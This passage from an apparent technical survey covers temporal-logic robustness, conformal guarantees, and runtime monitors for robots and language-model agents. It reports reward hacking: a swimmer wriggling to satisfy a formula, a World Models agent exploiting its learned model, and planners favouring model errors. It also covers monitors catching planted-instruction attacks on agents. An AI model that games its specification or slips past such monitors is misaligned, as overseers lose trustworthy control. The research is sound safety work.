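Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015), in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric*, use a stricter distance. They stretch and compress one trajectory's timeline to match the other as well as possible, without changing the order of events. The distance is the largest time shift or the largest remaining difference in value, whichever is greater. They prove that if two trajectories are less than δ apart and one satisfies a formula, the other satisfies a relaxed version of it. The relaxed version loosens each predicate's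 threshold by the most its value can change when the signals change by δ, and widens "until[a,b]" to "until[a − 2δ, b + 2δ]". The change is 2δ because the start and the end of the wait can each shift by δ.

A designer can apply this theorem in reverse by tightening the formula the model must satisfy. With δ = 0.2, distances in metres and times in seconds, requiring d ≥ 2.2 in the model ensures d ≥ 2 on the road, and meeting a deadline of 1.6 seconds in the model ensures meeting one of 2 seconds on the road.

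δ is hard to find because a search gives only a lower limit on the greatest mismatch, and an untried input may cause a larger one. Mismatches can also have trivial causes. Deshmukh and colleagues compared two models that differed only in the numerical method used to solve their equations, and this change was enough to violate a requirement on how quickly the system settles.

For systems with random behaviour, *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Qin, Hashemi and colleagues, 2023) requires only that the model's trajectory and the real one stay within ε of each other with a chosen probability. Suppose 99 per cent of a model's trajectories keep the 2-metre rule with more than 0.4 metres to spare, and the real distance stays within 0.4 metres of the predicted one in 98 per cent of runs. Then at least 97 per cent of real trajectories keep the rule, because at most 1 per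 cent can fail because the margin was too small and at most 2 per cent because the prediction was too far off.

### Correcting robustness with past errors

Conformal prediction turns errors on held-out data into a bound that holds with a chosen probability. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, apply it directly to robustness:

1. Collect K recorded runs that the predictor was not trained on, and predict the rest of each run from its beginning.
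2. For each run, subtract the actual robustness from the predicted robustness. A positive result means the prediction was too optimistic.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest. Let δ now be the allowed probability of failure, and take the error at position p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. Call it C.
4. Subtract C from the predicted robustness of a new run.

The guarantee is:

*P(actual robustness ≥ predicted robustness − C) ≥ 1 − δ*

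With 19 runs and δ = 10 per cent, p is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the three largest errors are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, then C, the 18th smallest error, is 0.4. A new run with a predicted robustness of 0.5 gets a lower bound of 0.1, while one with a predicted robustness of 0.3 gets −0.1 and no assurance of safety. The proof is that if the new run is like the other 19, its error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 20, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 18. This argument works for any predictor and any distribution of errors.

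Higher confidence takes more data. With 19 runs, the error bound for a 95 per cent guarantee has to be the largest error, 0.7. A 99 per cent guarantee needs at least 99 runs, and guaranteeing a failure rate of at most one in a million needs 999,999.

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method at a target of 95 per cent. In one test, a simulated F-16 fighter had to stay at or above 750 metres for the next 2 seconds. They computed C from 5,680 runs, and the error stayed within C in 96 of 100 new runs. In another test, two controllers steered a simulated car round a long bend. For each controller, they used only 200 calibration runs, and the error on a lane-keeping rule stayed within C in 95 of 100 new runs. One run broke the rule even though its predicted robustness was above C.

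They also describe an indirect version, which bounds the error in the state at each future step and then computes the worst robustness within those bounds. This can show which part of a formula is at risk of being violated. But the method divides the allowed failure probability among the steps. With 200 steps and a 5 per cent allowance, each step gets 0.025 per cent, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. For the F-16, the bounds were wider for later steps.

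The 95 per cent guarantee applies to all runs, including those the monitor doesn't approve. If the monitor approves one run in five, up to a quarter of the approved runs could violate the formula and the guarantee would still hold.

### When new runs differ from the old ones

The ranking argument requires the new run and the calibration runs to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. The thresholds in Embedding Temporal Logic depend on the same assumption. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) write in *When Environments Shift* that "these guarantees collapse" once the distribution shifts.

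One fix is to give more weight to the calibration runs that resemble the new conditions, as *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* does. If night driving will be three times as common as in the recordings, each night run gets three times its original weight. This doesn't help if the recordings contain no night driving.

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) instead assumes an upper limit on the shift. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues extend this approach to groups of drones in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025). In their experiments, they measure the shift by total variation, the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. The correction uses a larger past error, roughly the fraction 1 − δ + shift of the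 way up the ranking, where δ is the failure allowance. With a 20 per cent allowance and a shift of 0.172, it uses the error about 97 per cent of the way up instead of 80 per cent. If the shift is as large as the failure allowance, no finite correction is enough.

That condition is hard to meet. Zhao and colleagues estimated the shift of 0.172 for simulated drones whose reference speed fell from 6 to 5.9, so a speed change of less than 2 per cent used up most of a 20 per cent failure allowance. A rule that must hold in 99.9 per cent of runs would need a shift below 0.001, and confirming that would take a lot of data. Zhao and colleagues also used runs under the new conditions to estimate the shift, and designers may not have such runs before deployment.

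The repair roughly met its 70 per cent coverage target in their tests, with coverage of 78, 69 and 87 per cent for three different predictors. The one-point shortfall is well within chance for 100 test runs.

Rahaman and colleagues combine this kind of correction with a diffusion model, a type of generative network. Their correction accounts for the difference between what the network generates and the real data.

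### A planner that chooses its own runs

A planner can break the assumption even if the world's rules stay the same, because its choices affect what happens. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pedestrians crossing in front of a slow car. Data on these pedestrians don't show how people react when the car accelerates. The car's plan depends on how far pedestrians may stray from their predicted paths, which also depends on the plan.

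In their simulation, a pedestrian moves away from an approaching car, but the predictor doesn't account for this. A single calibration was meant to keep 90 per cent of pedestrians within a zone around their predicted paths, but the actual share fell to nearly zero. These misses weren't necessarily near collisions, since the pedestrians were getting out of the way. A pedestrian who froze or stepped forward could also invalidate the calibration, and that would be more dangerous.

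The proposed repair recalibrates after each new plan and adds a margin for the next change:

*next radius = radius from the latest data + β × largest change in the plan*

Here β limits how strongly pedestrians can react to a change in the car's controls. With this margin, coverage stayed at its target while the radius shrank from a cautious starting value to about 0.78, compared with 0.54 for the single calibration. But the method needs a value for β and a first plan already known to be safe, and this experiment used 1,000 runs of each plan. A manufacturer might manage that for a common driving manoeuvre, but an AI system could not when deciding whether to take an action that nobody has taken before.

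Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also tested a drone flying among five others. In that test, even the simpler methods avoided every collision, because the other drones had also learned to avoid collisions.

Planners also tend to select plans that the model is wrong about. Suppose a planner considers 100 dangerous plans, and the model has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly rating each one as safe. There is a 63 per cent chance that at least one looks safe, and a planner looking for high predicted robustness will favour it. A model that is wrong about 1 per cent of plans can therefore be wrong much more often about the plans the planner chooses.

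In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned model of a video game. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing. With the least random version of the model, it survived for about 2,100 time steps in the model but only about 190 in the real game, slightly fewer than an agent that moved at random. Adding randomness to the model made such tricks harder, and the best agent trained this way survived for about 1,100 steps in the real game. Checking a formula such as "always avoid fireballs" in the model would not have prevented the failure, because the predicted trajectories satisfied it.

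### Rare and dangerous situations

A learned model is likely to be least reliable where safety depends on it most, because accidents are rare in its training data. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many machine-learning methods tend to be "confidently incorrect in novel situations". They add that powerful AI will probably create new situations itself, so designers should assume that conditions will shift.

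Good coverage can hide this weakness. Suppose 1 per cent of runs are dangerous and the model always predicts that they will end well, while its predictions for the other 99 per cent are perfect. With enough calibration runs, C for a 95 per cent guarantee will almost certainly be zero, so the monitor will miss every accident even though the guarantee is true.

Testers can reduce this problem by calibrating on dangerous runs separately. Nineteen recorded near misses are enough for a 95 per cent guarantee about similar near misses, though C is then the largest of the 19 errors. Engineers testing driving systems can stage near misses on a test track, but for a harm that has never occurred, testers can calibrate only on another model.

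### What a proof over 1,000 steps is worth

Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that if a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong at each step, a flawless proof over 1,000 steps gives only about 37 per cent assurance about the real world. Reaching 99 per cent over the same number of steps would require an error rate of about 1 in 100,000 per step. At 1 in 1,000, assurance falls below 95 per cent after 51 steps, or about 5 seconds at ten steps per second.

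The estimate is pessimistic because it treats every error as fatal. Robustness can improve it, because errors smaller than the margin don't matter. Suppose errors above 0.5 metres occur once in 1,000 steps and errors above 1 metre once in 100,000. Requiring a margin of 1 metre instead of 0.5 then raises the assurance from 37 to 99 per cent. A designer using a logic with only true-or-false verdicts has no such margin to adjust.

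The estimate is also optimistic, because it assumes the error rate stays below 0.001 at each step *whatever happened earlier in the run*. If 0.001 is only the overall chance of an error at each step, the assurance could be zero, since every run could contain exactly one error, at a step that varies from run to run. The limit must also hold for the plans that the planner selects, which may exploit the model's errors.

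Critics may conclude that the world is too complex for this approach. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That answer is reasonable for deliberate schemes, but an AI can cause an accident without predicting anything accurately. Their stronger reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

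### Alternatives to trusting one prediction

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest checking a plan against a set of possible models. For people, the model can specify a range of possible behaviour, and the proof must cover all of it. If a pedestrian can walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, after 3 seconds they could be anywhere within 6 metres of their current position. The car must stay at least 2 metres away from that circle. The planner can't rely on an optimistic guess about where the pedestrian will go, but the car may be unable to move through a crowd, and the proof doesn't hold if the pedestrian runs.

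Runtime monitoring checks the prediction again as events unfold. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a monitor that computes the lowest robustness of any trajectory within the conformal error bounds. If that value is negative, a safety override takes control. The system can then be less cautious than if it planned for every possible behaviour, but the warning must come early enough for the override to work. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 4 seconds to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s², so a 2-second prediction may warn too late, while a longer prediction is less accurate. For a stationary obstacle, the stopping-distance predicate described earlier avoids this trade-off.

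The override needs a fallback controller, a simpler program that can bring the system to safety. An emergency-braking program relies on a model of the brakes and the road, which engineers can test far more thoroughly than a model of everything the main planner might do. As long as the fallback can still stop the car in time, the planner can act on a bad prediction without causing a collision. This is probably the best of the three approaches for driving, although the Cruise taxi shows that a fallback can do harm in some situations.

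Many actions outside driving have no fallback. Once an AI system has published instructions for making a pathogen, stopping the system doesn't withdraw them. So the check has to happen before the action, and for that check a cautious set of models is safer than a single model calibrated only on harmless cases.

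## What happens when a system is built to maximise robustness?

So far, formulas have mostly served to evaluate another program's behaviour. Engineers can also use a formula to build the system, as a constraint on a planner, a filter that changes unsafe actions just before they happen, or a reward for a learning system. Flaws in the robustness number that hardly matter for monitoring can then affect what the system does.

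### Constraints and filters

A planner that treats the formula as a constraint looks for the best plan among those that satisfy it. "Always" is easy to encode. If the rule is to keep a gap of at least 2 metres for 5 seconds, and the planner checks ten times a second, it becomes 51 inequalities that must all hold. "Eventually within 2 seconds (v ≤ 3)" is harder, because the planner may choose the moment. The usual encoding gives each of the 21 moments a switch z that is either 0 or 1:

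*v_k ≤ 3 + M(1 − z_k) for every moment k, and z_0 + … + z_20 ≥ 1*

Here M is larger than any possible speed. A switch at 1 enforces the limit at that moment, a switch at 0 lifts it, and the last condition requires at least one switch to be at 1. Long windows and nested operators need many switches, so these problems can take too long to solve while a robot is moving.

*Safety-aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a sampling planner. At each step, the planner makes many random changes to its current plan, simulates each version, and averages them, weighting low-cost versions far more heavily. Subtracting robustness from the cost is the obvious way to include a formula, but it requires every simulation to run to the end of the mission, because the robustness score depends on what happens there.

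Their alternative is a barrier function, which turns the formula into a condition on the current state and time. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second must slow to 3 within 5 seconds. A designer could let the permitted speed fall steadily from 13 to 3:

*h(v, t) = 13 − 2t − v*

If h is still at least zero after 5 seconds, the car has met its deadline. A filter changes each planned action only as much as needed to keep h from shrinking by more than a set fraction in one step. If that fraction is 10 per cent, an h of 3 can fall no lower than 2.7 in the next step, so h can approach zero but never cross it.

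The hardest test was a simulated 10-second mission in which a Mars rover had to avoid 13 obstacles and reach its base in the last second. With limits on the rover's acceleration, the results were:

| Method | Successful missions | Computing time per mission |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter | 20 of 20 | 18 s |
| Penalty for negative robustness | 12 of 20 | 1,058 s |
| Reward for higher robustness | 11 of 20 | 1,061 s |
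| Fixed penalty for each violation | 0 of 20 | 6 s |

Zhao and colleagues prove that a system satisfies the formula if it obeys a valid barrier condition exactly. Their program uses a faster linear approximation, which the proof doesn't cover. A filter also needs at least one permitted action at every step. In one run of an easier mission, no action was permitted at some step, and Zhao and colleagues excluded that run from the success rate. A badly chosen barrier makes this more likely, for example by requiring harder braking than the car can manage.

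### Rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a system to collect a high reward. In *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, Singh and Saha (2025) use the robustness of the most recent stretch of behaviour as the reward. Their formula for a one-legged hopping robot requires a forward speed above 0.5 at some moment within 15 steps, and a safe height and angle throughout 20 steps. The designer needs a simulator to train the robot in, but doesn't need equations for its movement.

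A reward can also ignore robustness. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) gives a simulated four-legged robot 1 point each time it completes a formula about visiting some landmarks and avoiding others. The right move depends on where the robot has already been, so one network reads the history and estimates the chance that the robot will complete the formula later. It passes its internal features to a second network, which chooses the actions. These features replace the timers and checklists that a designer would otherwise add to the state.

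The method earned an average reward of 0.091, compared with 0.072 and 0.057 for two methods that received an explicit checklist. Its lead over the better of the two could be chance, because that method's results varied widely between training runs. The new method was also the slowest to learn. A robot that almost satisfies the formula earns nothing, so it gets very little information early in training. Robustness should help, since it can measure how close a failure came to success.

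### Why the standard number is a poor training signal

Suppose a car's distances from a pedestrian at seconds 0 to 4 are 5, 3, 1, 1.2 and 4 metres. Under "always (d ≥ 2)" the margins are 3, 1, −1, −0.8 and 2, and the robustness is −1. If training raises the distance at second 3 from 1.2 to 2.5 metres, one of the two violations disappears, but the robustness is still −1.

The gradient, which lists how much the score changes when each distance changes slightly, is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). For a trajectory with 1,000 samples and five such rules joined by "and", 4,999 of the 5,000 entries would typically be zero. *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) calls this the shadowing problem, because the worst part of a formula hides improvements in all the others. The same problem occurred when Andreoni and colleagues trained their concept model.

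Researchers have proposed many replacements for the minimum. Four of them are:

- **Average over time:** the mean of all the margins.
- **Smooth minimum:** −γ ln(e^(−a/γ) + e^(−b/γ) + …) for margins a, b and so on. A larger γ gives more smoothing.
- **Arithmetic-geometric mean (AGM):** if any margin is zero or negative, AGM adds up the negative margins and divides by the number of all margins. Otherwise it adds 1 to every margin, takes the geometric mean and subtracts 1.
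- **Smoothened-summation-subtraction (SSS):** Singh and Saha's own measure, which is the average minus a penalty that grows with the gap between the best and worst margins.

The table applies them to the original trace (A), the improved trace (B), and a trace that always keeps half a metre more than the rule requires (C). For simplicity, it omits AGM's usual rescaling of margins to between −1 and 1.

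| Score | A: 3, 1, −1, −0.8, 2 | B: 3, 1, −1, 0.5, 2 | C: 0.5 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard minimum | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Average over time | 0.84 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| Smooth minimum, γ = 1 | −1.70 | −1.36 | −1.11 |
| Smooth minimum, γ = 0.1 | −1.01 | −1.00 | 0.34 |
| AGM | −0.36 | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| SSS | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

All four replacements reward the improvement from A to B, but each has a drawback. The average ranks both violating traces above the safe one, because a large distance at one moment can offset a near miss at another. The same trade-off made ordinary reward scores unattractive for safety rules. The smooth minimum with γ = 1 gives the safe trace a negative score. Setting γ = 0.1 corrects the sign, but B then scores only about 0.01 more than A, so most of the shadowing returns.

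AGM gets every sign right, but its score is discontinuous. If one margin is 0 and the other four are 1, the score is 0, and it jumps to 0.74 as soon as the first margin becomes slightly positive. AGM also scores being 1 metre too close for one second (−0.2) higher than being 30 centimetres too close for all five (−0.3), even though the first is closer to a collision. SSS ranks the three traces sensibly but gives A a positive score even though A breaks the rule twice.

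### No measure has every good property

Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that some such sacrifice is unavoidable. No way of scoring "and" can have all three of these properties:

- It is sound, so its sign matches the verdict.
- It is idempotent, so combining equal margins returns the same margin.
- It is smooth, so its gradient exists everywhere and never jumps.

The proof starts with "A and B" when A's margin is exactly 0 and B's is positive. A sound score must change sign when A's margin does, so a continuous one must be 0 at that point, however large B's margin is. If both margins start at 0, raising only one of them therefore leaves the score at 0. For a smooth function, the effect of two tiny changes is approximately the sum of their separate effects, so raising both margins by the same tiny amount should change the score by much less than that amount. This contradicts idempotence, which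 requires the score to rise by the full amount.

The standard minimum and AGM are not smooth. The average and SSS are not sound, and the smooth minimum is neither sound nor idempotent. Varnai and Dimarogonas keep soundness and idempotence, and require smoothness only where a single part has the lowest score.

They also show that if a measure avoids shadowing, its result must depend on where the brackets go. For example, a program that averages margins of 0, 0 and 3 all at once gets 1, but it gets 0.75 if it averages the last two first. Two engineers who write the same rule with different brackets could therefore train systems to behave differently.

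Singh and Saha argue that a reward doesn't need to be sound, because training only uses the reward to compare behaviours. They trained six simulated robots with each measure and tested every controller in 100 runs. These are the results for two of the robots, where "softmax" is a measure of the kind that Varnai and Dimarogonas recommend.

| Reward | Hopper: distance, safe runs | Swimmer: distance, safe runs |
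|---|---|---|
| Standard minimum | 12.1, 99 | −1.6, 100 |
| AGM | 12.7, 0 | 0.8, 100 |
| Smooth minimum | 0.0, 0 | 0.3, 100 |
| Softmax | 14.0, 100 | 0.1, 3 |
| SSS | 17.3, 100 | 7.2, 99 |

SSS covered the greatest distance with all six robots and had at least 99 safe runs with each of the five that had safety rules. The comparison favours it somewhat, because Singh and Saha tuned its settings on these robots but took the other measures' settings from earlier papers. For the smooth minimum they used γ = 1, which lowers the score of a 20-step window by about 3 when all its margins are equal. The margins are much smaller than that, so less smoothing might have worked better.

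### Tools that compute the gradient

Gradient training requires the derivative of the robustness score with respect to every value in the trajectory. STLCG++, a 2025 tool, computes robustness with operations that machine-learning software can differentiate automatically. Chevallier and colleagues point out that STLCG++ assumes evenly spaced samples, and they designed GradSTL to accept any spacing. In their demonstration, a simulated medical robot must fetch medicine, spend 5 seconds at the patient's bedside and return to its dock without hitting furniture or speeding. The initial path ran through obstacles, but after 500 rounds of adjustment it satisfied the formula.

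GradSTL's code is generated automatically from definitions checked by the theorem prover Isabelle. The proofs establish that the derivative is correct for any positive amount of smoothing. For the sign of the score, they establish correctness only in the limit as the smoothing approaches zero, so a positive score during training doesn't prove that the trajectory obeys the rule.

The size of the score can mislead too. GradSTL uses the same minimum and maximum operations to test whether a sample lies inside a time window as it does to evaluate the rule, so it compares seconds directly with other units. Suppose a car must always stay within a speed limit during the window, and its only violation is exceeding the limit by 3 metres per second, 0.4 seconds in. GradSTL's definition gives a score of −0.4 before smoothing, whereas the standard definition gives −3. Machine-checked proofs rule out errors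 in the calculus, but the score can still differ from the physical margin.

### When the score becomes the target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. A system that maximises robustness can run into this problem by exploiting a gap between the formula and its purpose, or by building in more margin than anyone needs.

The swimmer trained on the standard minimum looks like a case of the first. It finished 1.6 units behind its starting point, yet its average robustness was 0.37, the same as that of the SSS swimmer that covered 7.2 units. The formula requires only a forward speed above 0.1 at some moment in each window, so a robot can satisfy it by wriggling back and forth. The robot had learned to score well on the formula, though Singh and Saha present the result as a failure to learn to swim. Similarly, a car could raise its score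 on the braking rule discussed earlier by detecting fewer pedestrians.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-VLA*, report a clear case of excess margin. They trained a simulated drone to follow a written instruction, such as visiting certain places in order, while satisfying an STL formula about its position. One method added robustness to the training objective, and a variant doubled its weight. These are the results on formulas used in training:

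| Training | Formula satisfied | Average robustness | Worst robustness | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No formula | 41.3% | −0.35 | −9.11 | 90.5% |
| Imitating flights that satisfied the formula | 61.7% | 0.49 | −5.09 | 87.2% |
| Maximising smooth robustness | 76.2% | 1.62 | −5.72 | 68.5% |
| The same, with double weight | 78.8% | 2.33 | −5.79 | 45.0% |
| Logic-VLA | 82.0% | 0.81 | −1.62 | 89.0% |

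Doubling the weight raised average robustness by 44 per cent, but it raised the satisfaction rate by less than 3 percentage points and made the worst violation no milder. Most of the extra robustness evidently came from flights that already satisfied the formula. With the doubled weight, the drone failed its task more than half the time, although Wang and colleagues had assumed that the formulas and tasks didn't conflict.

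Logic-VLA starts with the same imitation training, then learns from pairs of flights in which one satisfied the formula and the other broke it. Training aims for a preference of fixed strength for the flight that satisfied it, so a stronger preference isn't rewarded further. Logic-VLA satisfied 82.0 per cent of formulas with unfamiliar structures and the double-weight method satisfied 81.8 per cent, but Logic-VLA completed the task in 87.5 per cent of flights, compared with 42.0 per cent for the double-weight method. Only Logic-VLA learned from flights that broke the formula, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of bounded training. A cleaner test would keep the maximising method but stop rewarding robustness above a set margin.

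Another way to weaken the pressure is to have people decide how the robustness score changes the reward. In *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025), a regulator runs a finished control program 100 times, computes its robustness on each rule and reports the worst problems. The designers then change the reward by hand and retrain. In a racing game, the share of runs that obeyed a rule about staying on the track rose from 8 to 99 per cent, and the share that obeyed the speed limit from 30 to 83 per cent. Across six rules, three of them for a small wheeled robot, the average gain was 39.5 percentage points.

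Some of that gain may come from extra training, since the wheeled robot's first version was under-trained. Sakano and colleagues also tested the new programs on the same rules that had guided the changes, so the results can't show whether behaviour improved in ways the rules don't cover. They want designers to have the regulator's formulas from the start. That would make the formulas easier to satisfy but less informative as a test, so a regulator would benefit from withholding a few.

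### A threshold or a quantity to maximise?

Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that the pressure to optimise stops. With STL, a designer can do this by capping the reward at a required margin r:

*reward = min(robustness, r)*

If the cap r is 0.5 metres, a car that always stays 2.5 metres from pedestrians gets the same reward as one that stays 10 metres away. Below the cap, robustness still indicates which way to improve. The cap can also have a physical basis, because the perturbation theorem gives the margin needed to cover a given prediction error.

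A cap of zero is probably too low. One method in the rover tests used this cap, penalising only negative robustness, and it didn't clearly beat the method that rewarded all robustness. Across eight combinations of mission and acceleration limits, with 20 runs each, it did better in two, worse in four and equally well in two. A planner that gains nothing from margin can settle right at the boundary, where a small error can break the rule. A positive cap r should help, but someone has to choose it, and if r is too large the drone's problem returns.

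Even when the score is capped, a system that is unsure of the outcome still has an incentive to make success more likely. A delivery robot that is 99.9 per cent sure of keeping its distance from people could raise its expected reward by locking them out of the corridor. A designer can deal with this by capping the probability too, so that 99.9 per cent counts as enough.

A cap also doesn't repair a bad formula. The backward swimmer had an average robustness well above zero, so a low cap would have done little to change its behaviour. And once a system has satisfied its formula, its other rewards determine what it does. A car with a capped safety score and an unlimited reward for progress will drive as close to the limit as its formula allows, and will use any gap in the rules that saves time. The pressure to do this goes away only if the task also has a point at which the system has done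 enough, such as arriving by nine o'clock.

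## Do these logics work for language-model agents?

Most of the systems described so far move through physical space. A language-model agent instead follows written instructions by calling tools, which are programs that might search a database, edit a file, send an email or pay a bill. Its trajectory is the log of those calls and their results. Temporal logic suits such logs because many of the rules people want agents to follow concern the order of events.

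### Two rules on a log of tool calls

Suppose an agent must never delete a file before a backup exists, and must never send data out after reading a private file. As formulas, these rules are:

*for every file f: always (if delete(f), then at some earlier step backup(f))*

*always (if send outside, then at no earlier step read private)*

Both rules look only at the past, so a monitor can judge a call when the agent proposes it and block it before it runs. "For every file" ensures that a backup of one file doesn't permit the deletion of another. Here is a short log:

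| Step | Call | Backup rule | Privacy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Back up report.txt | | |
| 2 | Edit report.txt | | |
| 3 | Delete report.txt | Kept | |
| 4 | Read salaries.csv, a private file | | |
| 5 | Email a colleague | | Kept |
| 6 | Delete notes.txt | Broken | |
| 7 | Email a lunch order to a restaurant | | Broken |

Step 3 obeys the backup rule even though the edits from step 2 are lost. A better rule would also require that the file hasn't changed since the backup. Step 7 breaks the privacy rule even though a lunch order contains no salaries. To allow this step, the monitor would have to track where the contents of each message came from.

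Neither rule needs a world model, because both restrict the agent's calls rather than their consequences. But if the agent deletes files by writing and running a script, the backup rule applies only if the "delete" predicate detects the deletion in the script.

### What the monitors prevent, and at what cost

Researchers had already proposed checks of this kind for agents programmed in formal logic. *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2020) describes one such scheme and repeats an earlier warning that specifying the requirements is the biggest obstacle to using it.

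*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives each rule a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, before any transfer of money, if the recipient isn't a family member, the agent must ask the user. In tests, an agent controlling a simulated household robot was given dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. It carried out up to 79 per cent of the instructions in a category without AgentSpec, and none with it. But the researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks. When the language model o1 wrote the rules, they caught about 71 per cent of the household hazards.

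*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a program that makes the language model generate a different tool call whenever the proposed one would break a rule. Under one such rule, a shop's customer-service agent may open an order only after it has successfully looked up the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C followed the encoded policies in every test. That guarantee depends on correct encoding, because Agent-C would enforce a mistranslated policy just as reliably.

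ProbGuard, from Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. It can stop the agent or prompt it to reconsider. These are results for the three systems:

| System and test | Unsafe outcomes, without and with it | Tasks completed, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household robot | 0–79% by type of hazard; 0% | 58.6%; 54.3% |
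| Agent-C, shop service by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.0%; 0% | 76.5%; 80.5% |
| ProbGuard, household robot, stopping the agent | 40.6%; 2.6% | 59.4%; 10.4% |
| ProbGuard, household robot, prompting the agent | 40.6%; 14.1% | 59.4%; 47.7% |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Agent-C's measure counts a task as complete only if the agent also followed the policy. An agent without Agent-C therefore gets no credit for finishing a task by breaking a rule, which may be partly why Agent-C seems to improve task completion. With the open model Qwen3-32B, Agent-C made tasks take 44 per cent longer.

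ShieldAgent (2025) takes a related approach, using a probabilistic logic to estimate how relevant each rule is to the situation. Two other related systems appeared in autumn 2026. *MENTOR* is a shield that enforces procedures, and the other system supervises agents with temporal contracts.

### What general rules miss

The rules in those tests were specific to one application. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested five general rules that should apply to almost any agent. Each rule requires approval before one kind of risky action, such as deleting something, moving money or sending data out. The monitor ran on existing logs, so it did not stop any agents.

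One collection included attacks that used planted instructions to turn the agent against its user. The monitor flagged 70.1 per cent of the successful attacks, but also 29.3 per cent of the ordinary runs. It flagged 52.4 per cent of the successful attacks before the final harmful call, and another 17.7 per cent only at that call. In a second collection, where harm builds up through calls that look harmless individually, it flagged 71.8 per cent of the cases. Many of those it missed ended in actions outside the five kinds, such as changing a spam filter or a calendar entry.

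The false alarms occur because the user speaks only once in the first collection, before the agent has proposed anything, so no log contains an approval. The rule "Risky actions need approval" therefore flags every risky action. In a third collection, where agents must ask users before changing anything, users gave permission before the change in 52.5 per cent of the logs. The rules would probably work better there, but that collection contains no labelled attacks to test them on.

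More specific rules also help. For the banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues replaced "no transfer without approval" with "no transfer to anyone who hasn't appeared in the account records". False alarms fell from 44 to 24 per cent of ordinary runs, but detection also fell, from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent of successful attacks. Checking the new rule requires the account records as well as the transfer itself.

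Compliance also depends on how the monitor responds to a violation. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, tested seven language models on multi-step procedures. Blocking a bad call with a warning, but allowing it if the agent insisted, improved compliance for five of them. Ending the run after repeated violations left three models less compliant than they were without a monitor, because they had no chance to recover. Stopping can also cause harm, for example if an agent has taken money from one account and not yet paid it into the other.

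### SENTINEL and household robots

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, look for the stage at which a language model controlling a simulated household robot goes wrong. The framework, first published in October 2025, has three levels:

1. **Meaning.** The model translates safety rules from English into linear temporal logic (LTL). A program checks whether each formula is equivalent to one written by experts.
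2. **Plan.** The model lists the main steps of a task, and a program checks them against the rules.
3. **Trajectory.** The model turns the plan into detailed actions, and a simulator runs them. The program merges several runs into a tree and checks whether every branch obeys the rules.

A revised version of the paper covers newer models. These are the results for the five strongest text models:

| Model | Rules translated correctly | Safe plans | Safe trajectories | Safe and successful trajectories |
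|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 89.9% | 67.3% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 91.9% | 55.0% | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 91.2% | 26.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 86.5% | 30.7% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.5% | 96.5% | 34.9% | 15.0% |

These models broke a rule in 33 to 73 per cent of their trajectories. Four small open models did far worse at the first two levels, and two of them, Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral 7B, translated at most about 1 per cent of the rules correctly. Four models that could see the scene broke a rule in 23 to 45 per cent of trajectories. The safest of these, Gemma-3-27B, completed fewer than 5 per cent of the long tasks, so it may have broken fewer rules partly because it did little.

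DeepSeek V3.1 was best at translating rules and planning, but about two thirds of its trajectories were unsafe. The plans and trajectories come from different simulators and tasks, so the drop in performance doesn't measure execution errors alone. Some errors clearly do occur during execution, though. In 20 tasks, the robot had to carry a lit candle and keep it at least half a metre from anything flammable. None of GPT-5's 100 attempts was both safe and successful. In one attempt, the program that turned GPT-5's instructions into movements made the robot carry the candle past a towel.

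Zhan and colleagues state that their method detects violations but gives no formal safety guarantee, because it checks only the runs it has sampled. They used five runs per task. If a robot breaks a rule in 10 per cent of runs, five independent runs have a 59 per cent chance of containing no violation.

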